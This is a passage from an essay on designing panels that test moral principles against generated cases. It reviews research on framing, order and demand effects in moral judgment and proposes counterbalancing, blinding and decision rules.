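Demaree-Cotton reached a more reassuring conclusion. She collected experiments on moral judgment and used the percentage-point difference between the two groups' verdicts in each to estimate how many participants would have given the same verdict under either framing. The average was 80% among the 30 significant effects. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for initial trust in a moral intuition, though she doesn't hold a strong view on the threshold.

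Her figure is compatible with the pooled estimate for valence, because her survey hardly covers valence. Nearly all the effects in it come from changing the order of cases. Only four come from changing the wording, each time by replacing "you" with a named man, which she suspects is morally relevant. Her survey omits the comparison of "kill" and "save" because Petrinovich and O'Neill's study asked participants what they would do or what someone should do, without separating moral from practical reasons.

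She also argues that the experiments overstate the problem for ordinary moral beliefs. They mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less for strongly held attitudes. Even if she is right, framing remains a problem for panels, because generated cases are often strange dilemmas and a search for close majorities will favour the ones on which opinions are weak.

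McDonald and colleagues object to the subtraction itself. A difference between two groups, they argue, is not the chance that a framing determined a randomly chosen person's verdict, because it hides differences in how individuals respond. A little algebra shows how much it can hide. Let p be the share of people who approve of an act under one framing and q the share who approve under the other. The share who would change their verdict then lies between these limits:

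lowest = |p − q|

highest = the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

If 60% of people approve under one framing and 40% under the other, Demaree-Cotton's method implies that 20% would change their verdict. That is correct if the wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. But the same figures could arise if everyone changed, with 60% moving from approval to rejection and 40% moving the other way. That is unlikely, but comparing two separate groups can't rule it out. Her 80% is therefore the highest share of stable verdicts that the data allow.

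To find the actual share of people whose judgments change with the framing, researchers have to show both framings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect this way. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is a narrower claim than saying that moral judgment in general is unreliable.

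McDonald and colleagues also pooled the few studies of valence that used this design and found d = 0.67. This looks larger than 0.50, but the two figures use different units. The within-subjects figure divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, which is smaller than the standard deviation of their ratings when the two ratings are closely related. If r is the correlation between them and the ratings spread equally under both framings,

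standard deviation of changes = standard deviation of ratings × √(2(1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.66, the multiplier is about 0.82, and 0.67 converts to about 0.55 on the between-subjects scale. The two designs then give roughly the same result.

The value of 0.66 comes from a study that did not change the framing. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later, changing only the agents' names. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the scale's midpoint, and 16% did for a dilemma about a shark. People who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of these changes, so few of the changes seem to have resulted from further thought.

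Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the framing stays the same, so an organiser who shows them a second framing a week later can't attribute every changed verdict to the wording. Some judges should see the same framing twice, to measure how often this happens. If 30% of judges switch sides when the framing changes and 16% switch when it doesn't, only about 14 percentage points are evidence of a framing effect.

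A generated case can also contain several misleading features at once. If three features each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry but replies that nobody had studied how several framings interact. They might reinforce each other or partly cancel out.

### One framing for each judge or all of them

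Giving each judge one framing keeps the first reactions separate, but it takes many judges. With two framings, an organiser needs about 324 judges per framing to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.22 in ratings, or about 63 per framing for d = 0.50. If the same judges rate both framings and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.66, about 110 judges in total give the same chance of detecting the smaller effect. This design depends on judges answering the second question afresh, which is more likely if the organiser waits a week and changes the names, as in the study of stability.

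Showing the framings side by side lets judges notice that the versions are morally equivalent and reconsider their ratings. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings in a pair differed 62% of the time. That figure includes differences of a single point, and the average gap was about one point, so it doesn't mean that 62% of verdicts flipped.

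Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before, and a second group saw both members of each pair together. A third group first reviewed their own earlier ratings and said whether they were consistent, then saw the pairs together. A score combining the number and size of the inconsistencies fell by an average of 23%, 38% and 48% in the three groups, respectively. The benefit of seeing pairs together was statistically significant, but the further benefit of first being asked about consistency was not. Among pairs that people had originally rated inconsistently, 52% became fully consistent in the second group and 38% in the first.

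Judges don't seem to need to be told to be consistent. Noticing an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some reduced inconsistencies without openly recognising them, and others recognised them and left them alone. A colleague may be more likely than the judge to notice an inconsistency. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that they do, in two experiments with samples representative of the UK population. An organiser could have someone else compare a judge's verdicts and ask about any mismatch, without suggesting which verdict to change.

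Judging cases side by side carries its own risk when they differ in more than wording. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When participants considered the acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many others as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they considered both together, the ranking reversed. A plausible explanation is that the number of lives saved means more to people when they can compare it with another number. Neither ranking is automatically the correct one.

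This could decide the result for a panel testing the principle of saving the most lives. If the shark case appears next to one in which the same sacrifice saves only two people, the five swimmers may seem more important and judges may accept what the principle requires. The organiser should therefore put only framings of a single case side by side. Judges should also answer in the same way each time, because Landy and colleagues found further reversals when they compared a matching task with choosing between the acts and with rating them. In a matching task, people typically adjust a value until two options seem equal.

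The two approaches work best in sequence. Each judge first reads one randomly chosen framing and records a verdict that nobody can later change. The judge then sees all the framings together, gives a second verdict, and explains any change. The first verdicts measure the effect of wording, and the second show what judges think once they can see that effect. Reversing the order would spoil the measurement because judges can't forget framings they have already read.

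### Whether equivalent wordings convey the same information

All of this assumes that the framings are equivalent. David Mandel objects that people may read the numbers of lives saved or lost as minimums. If they do, readers of the two versions have understood different facts, so they could disagree without either being inconsistent.

McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to establish this case by case, that it would not change the measured size of the effects, and that framing effects still show unreliability wherever the framings are truly equivalent. All three points are correct, but they leave much of the objection unanswered. If some of the pooled framings conveyed different information, d = 0.22 measures a change in answers that is only partly error. The criterion for including studies doesn't rule this out. It required both versions of a scenario to have the same expected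 value, and the disease problem as written meets that condition however people read its numbers.

A panel has an advantage over a meta-analysis because it can examine and rewrite each case. For example, "Exactly 200 of the 600 people will live, and the other 400 will die" rules out Mandel's reading. The checkers' factual questions can show whether readers have understood this wording. Wording can also hint at what the writer thinks is important. Telling judges that their version was chosen at random gives them less reason to look for such hints.

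If the gap between framings disappears after these repairs, the judges probably misunderstood the case the first time. If it remains, there is stronger reason to call it an error of judgment. Either way, the organiser can't count the original result as a refutation, because a judge who imagined different facts was not judging the case as the refuter meant it. Mandel's objection therefore matters a great deal for whether people are irrational, but less for what the panel should do next.

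### Deciding when the framings disagree

Three framings will often produce three different results. Suppose that 80% of judges reject the act in one framing, 45% in another and 40% in the third. The average is 55%, so a rule based on the average counts the case as a refutation, although a majority rejected the act in only one framing. One very effective misleading phrase can therefore push the average above 50%. The average also depends on which framings the organiser includes. Two versions about the fisherman's death and one about the swimmers' rescue will bias the average, so each one-sided framing should be paired with one that favours the other side.

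Another rule counts the case if most of the framings produce a rejection. The strictest rule counts it only if every framing does. The table compares these two rules with using a single framing. It assumes that results in different framings are independent and that a sound refutation has a 90% chance of passing in each. A false refutation is assumed to always pass in the framing that misleads judges and to have a 0.5% chance of passing in each of the others.

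| Rule | Chance that a sound refutation passes | Chance that a false one passes |
|---|---|---|
| One framing, the misleading one for the false case | 90% | 100% |
| At least two of three framings | 97% | 1% |
| All three framings | 73% | 0.0025% |

The 73% figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so under the strictest rule the panel would discard more than a quarter of the cases that really do count against the principle. The loss grows with each added framing, and with ten framings only 35% of these cases would pass. Someone could protect the principle by asking for more framings, so the organiser should fix the number in advance.

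A 90% chance of passing is also optimistic for a small panel. If 60% of all potential judges would reject an act under any framing, a majority of a random group of 21 will reject it about 83% of the time. Three such groups will all have a majority for rejection only about 56% of the time, even though wording has no effect.

The weakest assumption in the table is that results are independent across framings. Framings of one case share a plot, so a sound refutation that passes in one will often pass in the others. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of three framings, its chance of passing in all three is between 70% and 90%, depending on how closely the results are correlated. Correlation raises the chance that a false refutation passes in all three by far more. If the misleading feature is an irrelevant extra option that appears in every framing, the case may pass in all of them, and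 none of these rules will stop it.

A panel can sort cases into three categories. It can accept a refutation when every framing leads to rejection, dismiss the case when none does, and mark the rest as unresolved. The unresolved cases then go to the side-by-side stage or to new judges. This keeps most of the protection of the strictest rule without permanently discarding sound refutations. It takes more judging time, but that time is best used for screening a search's successes.

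### What reframing detects and what it corrects

Reframing a case is a good way to detect errors caused by a feature the organiser has thought to vary. The evidence comes from moral scenarios and other kinds of choice. When judges are randomly assigned to framings, a large enough gap between their verdicts is unlikely to have any cause but the framing. A small gap in a single case is much harder to detect. With 40 judges per framing and opinion evenly divided, chance alone will produce gaps of up to about 22 percentage points in 95% of comparisons, while an effect of d = 0.22 produces a gap of only nine points.

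Organisers can get around this by pooling verdicts across cases. Suppose a generator uses "being killed" in 50 cases, and the organiser randomly assigns each case either that phrase or a neutral substitute. The organiser may then be able to tell from the pooled verdicts whether the phrase misleads judges, even when no single case is enough to tell. If it does, the organiser can remove the phrase from every case and have judges look again at the successes that contained it. A language model could suggest which phrases to try first, but the effect sizes above come from human participants, so the organiser would have to check the model's predictions against the panel's verdicts.

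Correction is harder because it requires a verdict to replace the distorted one. Averaging the verdicts from opposite framings may not give the verdict that judges would reach without any influence from wording. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* quote Daniel Kahneman's view that in some instances "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right about a given case, there is no verdict independent of wording to recover. The notes conclude that there isn't enough evidence to decide whether this holds for ethical judgments.

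Side-by-side judgment is more promising, since the judges choose which verdict to keep. However, *Fallible but improvable* measured whether people became more consistent, and a person can become consistent by giving up the better of two verdicts. A quarter of the inconsistent pairs also had the same gap between verdicts after people saw them together. So an organiser who finds that a verdict depends on wording can justifiably withdraw the refutation, but has much less reason to conclude that the principle gave the right answer.

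## Counterbalancing the order in which cases are shown

Even when a case's framings are matched, the case that judges read just before it can influence their ratings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured this influence in a 2015 experiment with three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, the agent diverts the runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In Push, the agent saves the five by shoving someone into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, by pulling a lever that drops someone there. Participants rated Switch and one of the other cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

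Participants who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of the midpoint. Those who had already judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, on the bad side, an order effect of d = 0.62. Order affected ratings of Drop and Push less, and in the opposite direction. Drop averaged 4.8 when it came first and 4.3 when it came second (d = 0.31), and Push averaged 5.5 and 5.2 (d = 0.18).

### Why verdicts on Switch move more than verdicts on Push

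In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found the same asymmetry in earlier research. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, for example, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, but only 78% did after judging a case about pushing a man off a footbridge. Acceptance of pushing was nearly the same in both orders (46% and 48%).

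They then ran their own experiment with five dilemmas about a railway employee who can save three workers only by doing something that kills a stranger. The act changes in small steps from pushing the stranger off a bridge to diverting the train with a switch. Fifty people judged all five cases in sequence, half starting with pushing and half with the switch. Of the 25 who started with the switch, 17 agreed that the employee should use it, while 17 of the 25 who reached it last disagreed. The average rating for pushing was 2.16 out of 6 in both orders.

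Wiegmann and colleagues describe this as a transfer of judgment. Someone who condemns one act tends to condemn the next if it seems similar, even if most people who see that act alone accept it. Of the 25 people who started with pushing, 20 rejected it, and only three of those changed to agreement later in the series. Approval didn't carry over in the same way. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 had changed to disagreement by the time they reached pushing.

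They offer two explanations, which could both be true and which their data can't separate. One is that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects pushing may reason that one must not kill an innocent person, which applies equally to the switch. Someone who starts by permitting the switch may not think of any principle that could apply to pushing. The other explanation is that pushing provokes a strong emotion, which keeps the verdict on that case steady and also affects later ones.

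The asymmetry seems to be a matter of degree. Wiegmann and colleagues first proposed that order affects only ratings of acts people normally accept, but they loosened this claim when order also affected a case that people rated slightly negatively. Ratings of Push also shifted a little in 2015. An experiment with 25 people in each order has only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.18, so the identical averages for Push don't show that order has no effect on it.

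### How a generator can exploit a fixed order

An organiser searching for refutations can easily create the conditions for a strong transfer without intending to, because asking a language model for variations on a successful case produces a run of similar cases. Wiegmann and colleagues expected order to matter more when neighbouring cases are similar. Their averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about d = 0.95 for the switch case, compared with 0.62 for Switch in a 2015 experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in other ways.

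Suppose the panel is testing the principle of saving the most lives, and reads each batch in the order the model wrote it. The principle implies that the railway employee ought to use the switch. Wiegmann and colleagues' figures suggest that 68% of judges will reject using the switch if the batch begins with pushing and moves by small steps to the switch, compared with 32% if the batch runs the other way. In the first case, the organiser will record a refutation. Only three of the 20 students who read the switch case alone rejected using the switch.

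If a search scores each case in its position in the list, it will tend to keep whichever order produces the refutation and reuse it in later batches. In Dezfouli and colleagues' key-pressing task, the adversary also increased people's errors by changing only the order of the shapes. The organiser should therefore discard the generator's order, draw new orders at random, and record which one each judge saw.

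The order of facts inside a case can also affect judgements. Wiegmann and colleagues set this effect aside, but they cite studies that found it in legal decisions and in children's moral reasoning. A text that mentions the fisherman's death before the rescue of the swimmers should have a counterpart that mentions the rescue first, and the organiser can treat the two as framings of the same case.

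### Whether order also changes verdicts on principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. They also reported that the order substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), participants considered the doctrine of double effect at the end of the questionnaire. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62% said that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. A likely reason is that people who read Push first more often rate the two acts alike, which leaves no difference for the doctrine to explain.

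The effect was larger when a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed in the same direction. In these cases, the same conduct, such as drunk driving, turns out harmless or fatal by chance. With both pairs in the order that encouraged unequal ratings, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

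Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this effect again in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the opposite direction to the earlier effect to 6 points in the same direction, so it excludes the earlier difference of 16 points. But the second experiment left out the moral luck cases, added the disease and nuclear scenarios, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect still occurs under those conditions. The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is much stronger, which is a reason to ask the panel about cases rather than the principle.

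### The Loop case

Thomson's Loop case, where the side track leads back to the five people, threatens the doctrine of double effect only if judges accept diverting the trolley. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) found that more people accepted the diversion when Loop followed Switch than when it followed Push, according to the summary in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017). A panel that has just read Switch is therefore more likely to count Loop against the doctrine than one that has just read Push. Comparing these two sequences can't show whether Switch raises approval or Push lowers it.

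Liao and colleagues argue that the finding undermines the use of verdicts on Loop as evidence. Order may also have influenced philosophers who have known the case for years. The philosopher Mike Otsuka, in a passage posted beneath Schwitzgebel's article, points out that Thomson introduced Loop alongside the ordinary trolley case. He suggests that philosophers might have rejected the diversion if they had first met a looping case alongside one like Push. When he showed students a bridge case and then a looping one, most of those who voted called the killing impermissible in both, though a show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence. He also mentions an online test that counted only the first case each person saw, in which opinion on a similar looping case was evenly divided.

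### A majority that exists in only one order

In the 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also counted how many participants gave both cases the same rating. For Drop and Switch, 46% did so when Switch came first and 70% when it came second. According to the doctrine of double effect, Drop is worse than Switch because it uses a death as a means. Suppose an organiser counts a pair against the doctrine whenever more than half the judges rate its cases alike. This pair then counts against the doctrine if everyone reads Drop first, but not if everyone reads Switch first.

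If half the judges read each order, the combined figure is

(46% + 70%) / 2 = 58%

The organiser would report a majority against the doctrine, and readers could not tell that the majority disappears in one of the orders. The average also depends on how many judges see each order, and it falls below 50% if more than five sixths of them read Switch first. Using equal numbers is a fair convention, but it gives no reason to think 58% is the right answer.

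About 335 people read the pair in each order, so the 46% has a margin of error of about five points, and the true figure could be slightly above half. The 24-point gap is more certain, with a margin of about seven points. An order effect of similar size can leave the majority result unchanged. For Push and Switch, only a minority gave equal ratings in either order, 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second.

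Counterbalancing thus stops one order from determining the result, but every judge still reads the cases in some order and can be influenced by it. Counterbalancing also can't establish whether 46% or 70% is the better guide. The organiser should report the results for each order separately and mark the pair as unresolved if they differ, as with framings that give different results.

Averaging can be just as misleading if the organiser uses a language model to screen cases before the panel sees them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, then reversed the order of the options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the reversal changed how the model ranked moral values or where its answers failed to form a ranking. Averaging across orders and levels of severity made four of the five models appear to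 have stable and nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets of questions. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have changed their answers.

### Choosing the orders and analysing first verdicts

The surest way to avoid order effects is to give each judge only one case. But with 40 judges per case, 30 cases would require 1,200 people, whereas 40 people would be enough if each judged all 30.

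If judges read only two or three cases, the organiser can use every possible order. Two cases have two orders and three have six, but four have 24 and five have 120. For longer lists, the organiser can use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each case appears exactly once in each position. Latin squares come from general experimental design, and the argument for using them here is mathematical, not based on experiments with moral panels.

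Some Latin squares are better than others. The simplest way to make one is to move the first case to the end each time, which gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B then comes straight after A in three of the four orders, so most judges would read B just after A. This square avoids the problem:

| Group of judges | First case | Second case | Third case | Fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
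| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The orders in a balanced Latin square place each case directly after each of the others exactly once. One square is enough for any even number of cases, but an odd number usually needs two. The organiser then randomly assigns equal numbers of judges to each order.

The organiser should also separately analyse each judge's verdict on the first case they read, because no other case in the session could have influenced it. As with framings, judges should not be able to change these verdicts later. With 80 judges and four cases, each case has 20 first verdicts, so chance alone can move a percentage by about 22 points in either direction. Each case would have the same number of first verdicts if the judges read only one case each, but having them read more lets the organiser use the later verdicts to measure how much order matters.

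First verdicts can suggest a different conclusion from the average. In the 2015 data, Drop averaged 4.8 and Switch 3.2 when each was shown first, a gap of 1.6 points in the direction the doctrine predicts. When each was shown second, the averages were 4.3 and 4.2. The first verdicts support the doctrine, although the 58% counts against it. But first verdicts can't show whether any individual judge considers the two acts equally bad, because each judge has seen only one of them. They are enough to test what a principle implies about a single act, such as whether Carl ought to make the noise. If the principle implies that two acts differ, the organiser may also want judges to compare them.

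Separating similar cases with unrelated ones might reduce the effect of one case on judgments of the next, but changing the setting does not always prevent it. Wiegmann and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill in which people rated their agreement with an act from −5 to +5. Average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first, but 1.5 when it followed two medical cases about killing a healthy person to save five others.

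When a reader suggested warning judges about order effects, Schwitzgebel replied that a warning might reduce the effects, but might also increase them by strengthening people's wish to be consistent.

### When an earlier case is a relevant comparison

The preceding case may be relevant. Someone who reads Push first may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who was in no danger. That seems reasonable to consider, and Kauppinen describes comparing closely related cases as part of how philosophers normally work.

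Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, an earlier case changes people's verdict on a later one. In a genuine ordering effect, the verdicts depend on the order even though people give them only after reading all the cases. Horne and Livengood accept that there is good evidence for updating effects but deny that such an effect is by itself a reason to distrust a judgment. They think the evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak. They add that if these effects made a judgment unreliable, we would also have to distrust memory, perception and deliberation, which are sensitive to order in the same way.

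Their argument applies to the ratings of Switch. The group that rated it 3.2 had not read Push or Drop, while the group that rated it 4.2 had read one of them, so the groups had different information. The 2012 result on the doctrine of double effect is closer to a genuine ordering effect, because all the philosophers had read every case before they considered the doctrine. However, they had also rated the cases as they read them, and the result did not replicate.

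Even if the earlier case is relevant, a panel shouldn't leave the choice of comparison to chance or to the generator. A search could select only comparisons that lead judges towards a refutation. The refuter and the defender can each choose comparison cases, and every judge should see all of them before giving a final verdict.

It may also help to ask judges which facts count for and against the act. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that order would not affect these judgments, even where it affects the overall verdict. Andow ran experiments on them and concluded that the burden of proof is on those who think framing makes them unreliable, though he didn't consider his results a strong defence of their reliability. In one experiment, 204 people considered both Switch and a case about pushing a man off a bridge, and 20% gave inconsistent answers about whether saving five people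 counts in favour of acting.

An order effect may arise because some judges lacked a comparison that others had. The organiser can test this by collecting a second round of verdicts. Judges record their first verdicts, read the remaining cases in different orders, and then judge all the cases again. If the groups that saw different orders now agree, the missing comparison probably caused the earlier gap. If they still disagree, either order affects them even when they have the same information, or they are sticking to their earlier answers to appear consistent. To find out which, the organiser can have some judges read every case before giving any verdict. If order still changes their verdicts, the organiser should not record a refutation that depends on the order.

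## Hiding the purpose of a case from the judges

Judges' beliefs about the test can influence them, just as wording and order do. If judges learn that the organiser hopes to refute the principle of saving the most lives, some may look harder for something wrong with what Carl does to the fisherman, while others may resist because they like the principle. The organiser can withhold this information, though experiments have produced conflicting results about how much difference that makes.

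### Four things an organiser can hide

If judges don't know which principle a case tests, their opinion of that principle is less likely to decide their verdict. A convinced utilitarian or a convinced opponent who knows what the shark case is for also knows which answer would count against their own view. Judges who don't know may still apply their own principles to Carl, but they have less reason to choose an answer to support or undermine the theory.

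Hiding the organiser's hoped-for verdict is meant to prevent demand effects, which occur when participants guess what a researcher expects and adjust their answers to match. Judges who know which principle is being tested can usually guess that the organiser would welcome a refutation. But an organiser's assistant can also reveal the hoped-for verdict without mentioning any principle, for example by introducing a case as "a really nasty one".

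Hiding who or what wrote the case prevents source bias, where a judge reads a text more or less charitably because of its author. The organiser can also hide who gains from the result, such as a philosopher whose book defends the principle or a hospital that allocates beds by it. This is meant to prevent allegiance effects, where people favour the side they work for or belong to.

### What happens when participants learn the hypothesis

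Most of the evidence on demand effects comes from outside ethics. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, respondents said whether a city should allow a white supremacist rally, after reading a news article that did or didn't stress the group's right to free speech. Before they began, randomly chosen respondents read a hint about the study's purpose or a plain statement of its hypothesis. In another survey, some respondents read that the researchers expected an effect in one direction, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite effect.

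Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

change due to the information = effect of the treatment on informed respondents − effect on uninformed respondents

On average, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Adding a 25-cent payment for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but made no detectable difference among respondents from a survey company.

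Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to a moral panel. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, they tested 2,254 people in three preregistered experiments, one of which used a moral dilemma. Participants who read the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing, but there was no evidence that their judgments changed. This is direct evidence about moral judgment, though from a single dilemma.

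Blunter cues have larger effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) showed this with about 19,000 participants and eleven tasks, most of them games or choices about money. The researchers told some participants that they expected anyone reading those instructions to give, invest or work more than usual, and told others that they expected less. The two groups' averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations, and the difference was not significant in most tasks. When the instructions instead said "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, the difference rose to about 0.6 standard deviations.

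If a panel is evenly divided and its ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.13 between opposite cues means that about 47% reject the act under one cue and 53% under the other. With a gap of 0.6, the figures are 38% and 62%.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The effects varied between studies, so a small average effect is compatible with some experiments finding none. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

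### Why a small effect can still change a panel's result

That conclusion applies to experiments, which usually compare two groups, whereas a panel often relies on a single percentage. Suppose that 35% of judges reject Carl's act when the question ends with the swimmers and 55% when it ends with the fisherman. If the judges learn that the organiser hopes for rejection, the figures might rise to 45% and 65%. The gap between the endings would still be 20 points, so Mummolo and Peterson's calculation would give zero. But overall rejection would rise from 45% to 55%, giving the organiser the majority they hoped for. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth make the general point that demand that moves both groups equally cancels out of the difference between them but still biases each group's average.

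Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked what an "ill-intentioned" researcher could achieve by applying opposite cues to the two sides of a comparison. They found no evidence that such a researcher could eliminate or reverse four classic effects, in the laboratory or online, but they found a risk of false positives in large online samples when the true difference was exactly zero. An evenly divided panel is in a similar position, since any influence toward one side produces a majority.

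Inattention may also explain some of the reassuring results. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, reports Gaurav Sood's view that this is why demand effects did not appear. If he is right, an organiser who recruits careful judges cannot rely on inattention to prevent demand effects.

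Mummolo and Peterson partly answer this by looking at respondents who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first experiment they took part in. The treatment in the next experiment affected these respondents about six percentage points more than it affected the others, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They calculate that even if demand caused the whole difference, it would add only two or three points to the average effect. Woodley and colleagues' participants had also taken in the hypothesis, at least well enough to change their beliefs about the study, so inattention is a poor explanation of that result.

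### Expectations that enter through the writer

Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, found a bias that arises when the test materials are written. They gave Yale undergraduates one of two opposite hypotheses about which mental states people ascribe to groups, such as companies, and asked them to write sentences to test it. Online participants then rated how natural the sentences sounded. The students tended to get the result they had been told to expect. Since they never met the raters, their expectations must have influenced the ratings through the sentences.

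The sentences were about consciousness, not morality, but a language model asked for cases against a principle has much the same task as those students. An organiser can make the request neutral by asking for situations in which saving several people would mean that one other person dies, without saying which verdict would be useful. This helps with the first batch, but the search then keeps the cases that judges reject, so the surviving texts come to reflect the organiser's hopes even if no instruction to the model mentions them.

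Presenting a case in person can also reveal which verdict the presenter expects. *A slugfest of intuitions* discusses stories that philosophers use to argue that a sentence can be true in one context and false in another. It suggests that people who present these stories informally may disclose, even unconsciously, the answer they expect. Mummolo and Peterson likewise note that demand effects in laboratory experiments come mainly from subtle cues in face-to-face contact, which an online survey removes. A panel that meets the refuter in person is exposed to those cues again. Judges should therefore get cases in writing, from software or from someone who doesn't know which verdict the organiser wants.

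### Working for a side

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie et al., 2013) tested allegiance effects directly. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to d = 0.85.

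People can also favour a side that has not hired them. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed the same or got worse. On average, respondents rated the same figures about 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the party they opposed.

These results may seem contradictory because participants had different reasons to act on what they knew. An anonymous survey respondent gets the same payment for any answer and will probably never hear from the researcher again. De Quidt and colleagues' participants changed their responses much more when the researchers asked for a favour, and Murrie's experts had a client, a professional role and a scoring task that left room for discretion. The studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.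 If it is correct, blinding achieves little on an anonymous panel that meets once, but matters much more when judges know the organiser, belong to a rival school of thought or would like another invitation.

### Labelling a case as machine-written

Research on machine-made moral reasoning suggests that source bias is possible, but the research covers judgments and advice, not cases. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. Participants rated evaluations by the language model GPT-4 above those by humans on almost every measure. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri also found that participants preferred the machine's assessments overall, but agreed less with those they believed a machine had written. The study did not assign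 these beliefs at random, so some participants may have attributed judgments to a machine because they already disliked them.

Who wrote a piece of advice matters because readers must decide whether to trust it, but the facts of a hypothetical case are stipulated, so Carl's situation is the same whoever invented it. Labelling the case as written by a language model could still lead judges to suspect a trick or dismiss an important detail as a machine's mistake. The organiser can measure this effect without lying to the judges by telling a random half that a language model wrote the case and telling the other half nothing about its author.

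Judges may still recognize generated cases without a label. When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants which evaluations came from a computer, the participants did better than chance. Having a person rewrite every case in the same plain style will make human and generated cases harder to tell apart, but someone needs to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the facts.

### Separating the verdict from the implication

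Someone has to know the principle to tell whether a verdict conflicts with it. The organiser can give that job to a separate group from the blinded judges. In the shark case, the judges would say what Carl ought to do, and the informed group would say what the principle implies he ought to do.

| | Blinded judges | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the case | The story of Carl, the swimmers and the fisherman, in one randomly chosen framing | The agreed list of facts, including who dies under each option |
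| Principle | Not shown | One ought to do what saves the most lives |
| Question | Is it true or false that Carl morally ought to make the noise? | Does the principle require Carl to make the noise? |
| Who wrote the case and who gains | Not shown | Not shown |
| The other group's answer | Not shown | Not shown until both have recorded their answers |

A coordinator from neither group then compares the answers. If the informed group says that the principle requires Carl to make the noise and the judges deny that he ought to make it, the case goes forward as a possible refutation, subject to the checks on framing and order. If the judges say that he ought to make it, the case doesn't count against the principle.

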